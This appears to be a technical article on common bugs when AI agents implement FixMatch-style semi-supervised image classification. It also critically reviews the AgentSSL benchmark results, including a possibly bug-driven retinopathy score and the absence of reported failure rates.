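If the files are sorted by class, the first line takes all 250 labelled images from one class. The second line collects every image under the data folder, including the test images, so the model trains on the images used to score it. The test labels don't leak, so the effect is probably smaller than that of the worst leaks, but the score no longer measures accuracy on new images. Some competitions allow this use of test images, so the agent has to read the rules.

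An agent could also overcorrect by mistaking an overlap between the labelled training set and the unlabelled pool for a bug. Sohn and colleagues deliberately put the labelled training images into the unlabelled pool, without their labels.

#### Running two loaders together

With 250 labels in batches of 64, the labelled loader has four batches, while the unlabelled loader has 112.

```python
for (x, y), (u_weak, u_strong) in zip(labelled, unlabelled):
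```

Python's `zip` stops when the shorter loader runs out, so each pass takes four steps and uses fewer than 1,800 of the 50,000 unlabelled images. An agent that plans 200 passes gets 800 steps instead of about 22,000, and Python raises no error. Calling `next` on each loader, as in the FixMatch code above, raises `StopIteration` on the fifth step unless the program restarts the shorter loader.

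A loop that restarts the loader can also fail. If there are only 40 labeled examples, the batch size is 64, and the loader drops incomplete batches, it produces no batches. The loop keeps restarting the loader, and the run hangs until its time limit.

#### Marking images as unlabelled

Programs often use −1 as the label for "unknown". If this label reaches PyTorch's cross-entropy function, the program stops with `IndexError: Target -1 is out of bounds`. On a GPU, the message is often the vaguer `CUDA error: device-side assert triggered`.

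The same value can pass unnoticed if the program converts labels into rows of zeros and ones:

```python
targets = torch.eye(10)[y]
```

In Python, an index of −1 means the last item, so every unlabelled image gets the label of the last class, which is "truck" in CIFAR-10. A program that sets the number of classes by counting distinct labels also counts −1 as a class. It gets 11 classes instead of 10, and the model learns that nearly every image belongs to the class "unknown".

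#### Making pseudo-labels

The `torch.no_grad()` line in the FixMatch code keeps the program from adjusting the weights through the pseudo-labels. Choosing the most probable class already prevents this, so FixMatch would learn the same thing without the line. But without it, PyTorch would store intermediate results for 960 images per step instead of 512, which could exhaust the GPU's memory.

The line matters much more if an agent uses the full list of probabilities as the target:

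```python
target = torch.softmax(model(u_weak), dim=1)
logp = torch.log_softmax(model(u_strong), dim=1)
loss_u = -(target * logp).sum(dim=1).mean()
```

Training can now lower the loss by changing the target to match the prediction. The easiest way to make the two agree is to predict the same class for every image, and only the labelled images counteract this. The run still finishes normally, but the model is worse.

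The opposite mistake is to put the strong copies inside the `no_grad` block as well. The program still prints a sensible value for `loss_u`, but the unlabelled images no longer affect the weights. PyTorch raises no error, because the labelled loss can still adjust the weights.

#### Keeping the two copies straight

If the loader returns the strong copy first and the training loop treats it as the weak one, the program still runs because both arrays have the same shape. Sohn and colleagues tested each half of this mistake separately, on a CIFAR-10 split where the correct method reaches about 95% accuracy. When they made pseudo-labels from strong copies, training diverged early. When they trained on weak copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and gradually collapsed to 12%. Even the peak is below the roughly 60% a model reaches without unlabelled images.

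An agent might also create separate loaders for the weak and strong copies. If each loader shuffles independently, the pseudo-label from one photograph is attached to a different photograph. The weak and strong copies at each position in the batch must come from the same image.

#### Setting the threshold

If no image ever passes the threshold, loss_u is always zero and FixMatch becomes plain supervised training. This happens if an agent writes the threshold as 95 instead of 0.95, or if the model is never confident because the task has hundreds of similar classes. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, accuracy would be around 60%, which looks reasonable for so few labels.

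A threshold that is too low does less damage on this dataset. With a threshold of 0.25, every image passed at the end of training and 6.4% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, but the test error was only 1.6 percentage points higher than with 0.95. The same setting may not be safe on other datasets. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Sohn and colleagues changed the threshold to 0.7 and λ to 10.

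If no image passes the threshold, a program with the averaging bug, `(each * mask).sum() / mask.sum()`, divides zero by zero. The loss becomes "not a number", and so do the weights after the next update. PyTorch doesn't stop the program, and the final model usually predicts one class for everything.

#### Making the final predictions

Sohn and colleagues make predictions with a moving average of the model's weights instead of the latest weights. For ImageNet, each step keeps 99.9% of the old average and adds 0.1% of the current weights. After 800 steps, the untrained starting weights still make up 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 45%, of the average. An agent whose `zip` loop ended each pass early would therefore submit a model still made up almost half of untrained weights, even if the latest weights were good. After 22,000 steps, the starting weights would make up practically none of the average.

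The table marks each bug as fatal or silent and gives a quick way to find it.

| Bug | Type | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| All labels come from one class | Silent | Count labels per class |
| Test images in the unlabelled pool | Silent | Compare the file lists |
| `zip` ends with the shorter loader | Silent | Count steps per pass |
| Labelled loader runs out | Fatal | Run past its last batch |
| Labelled loader has no batches | Fatal if the program waits for one | Print the loader's length |
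| −1 reaches the cross-entropy function | Fatal | Print the smallest label |
| −1 selects the last class | Silent | Count labels after conversion |
| Gradients flow through soft pseudo-labels | Silent | Check that the target has no gradient |
| Weak and strong copies swapped | Silent | Look at a few of each |
| Copies come from different images | Silent | Compare file names |
| Nothing passes the threshold | Silent | Print the share that pass |
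| Loss averaged over confident images only | Silent | Recalculate one batch by hand |
| Moving average started too recently | Silent | Score the latest weights too |

An agent implementing a standard method can also check its code against a known result, which most new pipelines don't have. It can run the same code on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and see whether accuracy approaches 95%. A full run of a million steps would rarely fit an agent's budget, but a shorter run should still clearly beat training on the labeled images alone.

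### How agents did in AgentSSL

Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, tested agents on semi-supervised image classification. They used six datasets that Zhang and colleagues had chosen because pretrained models find them hard:

- DTD, photographs of 47 textures;
- SUN397, scenes in 397 categories;
- RESISC45, aerial and satellite images in 45 categories;
- Retinopathy, photographs of eyes in five grades of diabetic disease;
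- CLEVR, computer-generated scenes in which the model counts objects;
- KITTI, the driving photos with four distance classes.

Each dataset had two label budgets, for 12 settings in total. For each setting, Lin and colleagues drew three random splits into labelled and unlabelled images and ran one agent on each split. They then ran each agent's program on the other two splits and averaged its accuracy over all three, because accuracy depends so much on which images are labelled.

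The agents worked in AIRA-dojo, the tree-search scaffold also used for AIRS-Bench, for 8 hours on the smaller datasets and 15 on the larger ones. The main search started with five drafts, always tried to debug a faulty program, and allowed up to five repairs in a row. Two other search rules allowed 10 and 20. Lin and colleagues compared the rules in three settings and found similar accuracy, but the rules also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of allowing more repairs.

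Agents received one of two kinds of feedback. The first was validation accuracy on a few labelled images held out from training. The second was an average of eight statistics that need no labels, such as how well the predicted classes match natural clusters in the data. Only the second kind was possible on RESISC45 with one label per class, because holding out a label would leave its class with none for training.

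The human baselines were five semi-supervised methods, including FixMatch, and ordinary supervised training, each with many settings. The table compares the human and agent programs with the highest test accuracy. The last two columns show how many points an agent lost by choosing its program with its own feedback instead of test scores.

| Dataset, labels per class | Best human program | Best agent program | Difference | Lost, choosing by validation | Lost, choosing without labels |
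|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 3 | 66.0% | 68.9% | +2.9 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| DTD, 6 | 73.0% | 73.8% | +0.8 | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| SUN397, 3 | 69.7% | 69.1% | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| SUN397, 6 | 73.3% | 72.4% | −0.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| RESISC45, 1 | 76.1% | 79.8% | +3.7 | – | 14.4 |
| RESISC45, 2 | 86.9% | 81.0% | −5.9 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Retinopathy, 40 | 50.7% | 72.5% | +21.8 | 38.1 | 24.1 |
| Retinopathy, 80 | 54.4% | 73.5% | +19.1 | 47.3 | 18.6 |
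| CLEVR, 10 | 46.5% | 51.6% | +5.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| CLEVR, 20 | 66.8% | 52.9% | −13.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| KITTI, 5 | 41.5% | 49.7% | +8.2 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| KITTI, 10 | 45.7% | 53.5% | +7.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 |

Agents wrote the best program in 8 of the 12 settings and used less computing time, about 2,500 GPU-hours compared with 7,600 for the human baselines. But comparing only the best programs favours the side with more candidates, because programs vary in quality and the top result depends partly on luck. Lin and colleagues' results include 12,729 trained programs from agents and 4,248 from the human baselines.

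Unlabelled data explains only part of the agents' success. In three of the 12 settings, the best human baseline was supervised training, which ignores the unlabelled images. Lin and colleagues also ran agents without unlabelled data on DTD, RESISC45 and KITTI. Agents with the unlabelled data averaged about two points higher with label-free feedback and about one point higher with validation. On two further tasks, finding fish and antelope in wildlife footage, access to unlabelled images made little difference.

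### The retinopathy result

The two largest gains and the largest selection losses all come from Retinopathy, and they are open to doubt. *Combining Fine- and Coarse-Grained Classifiers for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2020) reports that 73.8% of the test images in the original Kaggle competition show no disease. A program that always answered "no disease" would therefore score about 74%, slightly more than the best agent programs.

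The test set in AgentSSL probably has similar proportions. Zhang and colleagues list 42,670 test images for this dataset, and *Identifying the key components in ResNet-50 for diabetic retinopathy grading* (2021) gives the same number for the competition's official test set.

Lin and colleagues attribute the performance of their best Retinopathy program to its use of similar labelled images and the natural order of the disease grades. The code in their appendix suggests another explanation. The program calculates a probability for each of the five grades, then subtracts the same constant from all five and replaces any negative result with a tiny positive number. If the constant is larger than every probability, all five grades tie, and PyTorch picks the first, which should be "no disease".

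The program sets this constant by testing itself on the labelled images. The constant is the 80th percentile of one minus the probability it gave to each correct grade. Suppose it gave the correct grade a probability below 10% for a fifth of the images. The constant is then 0.9, and the program answers "no disease" for nearly every photo where it isn't more than 90% sure of one grade. If it nearly always predicted "no disease", the study's most impressive result came from a silent bug, but Lin and colleagues don't report how often it predicted each grade.

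This would also explain why the agents' feedback was misleading. The labelled images contain equal numbers of each grade, so a program that always answers "no disease" scores only 20% in validation. An agent choosing by validation score would reject this program, which does very well on the test but would be of little use to a doctor. On Retinopathy, both kinds of feedback could be negatively correlated with test accuracy. Part of the 47-point loss may therefore reflect a difference between the validation and test images rather than a poor choice of program.

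With Retinopathy excluded, agents still wrote the best program in 6 of 10 settings, but their average advantage over the best human program fell from 4.0 points to 0.7.

### Choosing a program with few labels

The selection problem remains on the other datasets. KITTI with five labels per class has only 20 labelled images in total. If a program's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its accuracy on 20 images is

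√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. An agent can't reliably separate two programs that differ by five points, let alone find the best of several hundred. Cross-validation can't create more labels, and each round has fewer left for training.

Scores that need no labels avoid this shortage but depend on assumptions about what makes a model good. Some measure the features that a network extracts from the images. Agents often wrote programs that used the same unmodified pretrained network and differed only in what they did with its features. A score based on those features is the same for all such programs.

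The same difficulty arose with human-designed programs. Zhang and colleagues combined seven label-free scores to choose a method's settings, and the chosen version was on average 2.6 points less accurate than the best one, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Lin and colleagues used a similar ranking to choose among all the human methods and settings together, and the average gap was about 13 points. Much of that gap also came from retinopathy, where accuracy fell short by 24 and 43 points.

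To study the problem separately, Lin and colleagues released ProgramSelectBench, a set of predictions from 16,977 trained programs, grouped into 35 selection tasks. Researchers can use it to test a selection method without training anything. Label-free scores were erratic even on a single dataset. On CLEVR, three of them lost 0 to 3 points when choosing among programs from agents with validation feedback, but 15 to 39 points when choosing among programs from agents with label-free feedback.

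With at most 25 labelled test images, methods that choose which images to label had much smaller losses than the label-free scores. Labelling random images did about as well as the more elaborate methods, but its results varied a lot between repetitions. Two of the elaborate methods were steadier but could get worse with more labels. In one Retinopathy task, both found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then switched after 40 labels to one that was 30 points less accurate.

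Labels used for selection can't be used for training, so Lin and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same total number of labels. One version trained on all the labels and chose a program without any. The other trained on half and chose a program using the rest, which were for randomly picked images. The second version scored 26 points higher on Retinopathy and 10 higher on KITTI, but 0.8 to 5.8 points lower on the other four datasets. Splitting the labels is worthwhile when label-free scores fail badly, but an agent may be unable to tell that they have failed until it has some labels to check them against.

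### The missing failure rate

AgentSSL measures how accurate semi-supervised pipelines are when they work, not how often agents fail to build them. Its headline accuracies come from the best working programs. Every search began with a supervised program that already trained a model, so that agents could concentrate on using the unlabelled data. The task also supplied the pretrained networks and a fixed interface with two functions, one for training and one for prediction. Agents didn't have to write an output file.

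The paper's analysis of how feedback relates to test accuracy likewise covers only programs that ran without a detected bug. Lin and colleagues give the maximum number of repairs but not how many programs needed repair, how many repairs succeeded or how many programs the agents abandoned. ProgramSelectBench can't supply these counts because it contains only programs that produced predictions.

A failure rate per run would mean little here, because an agent that broke every new program could still fall back on the one it started with, and almost every run could end with a valid result. It would be more informative to measure the share of new programs that crash and the share that run but gain nothing from the unlabelled images, though the second is harder to measure. Lin and colleagues used a language model to identify the semi-supervised methods in each program and checked the results by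 hand, but a program can contain a method that has no effect. For example, FixMatch would still count as pseudo-labelling even if no image passed its threshold.

No other evaluation appears to report an outright failure rate for semi-supervised tasks, and many don't include such tasks. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), for example, tests agents on the 13 tasks in the MLGym suite, which range from image classification to video games, but none is semi-supervised. The AIRS-Bench failure rates aren't a substitute, even though those agents used the same scaffold, because they had weaker language models and started from an empty folder. To measure the rate directly, researchers could give agents a few labelled images, a large unlabelled pool and no code, then count how many runs deliver a valid file and how many of those beat supervised training on the same labels.
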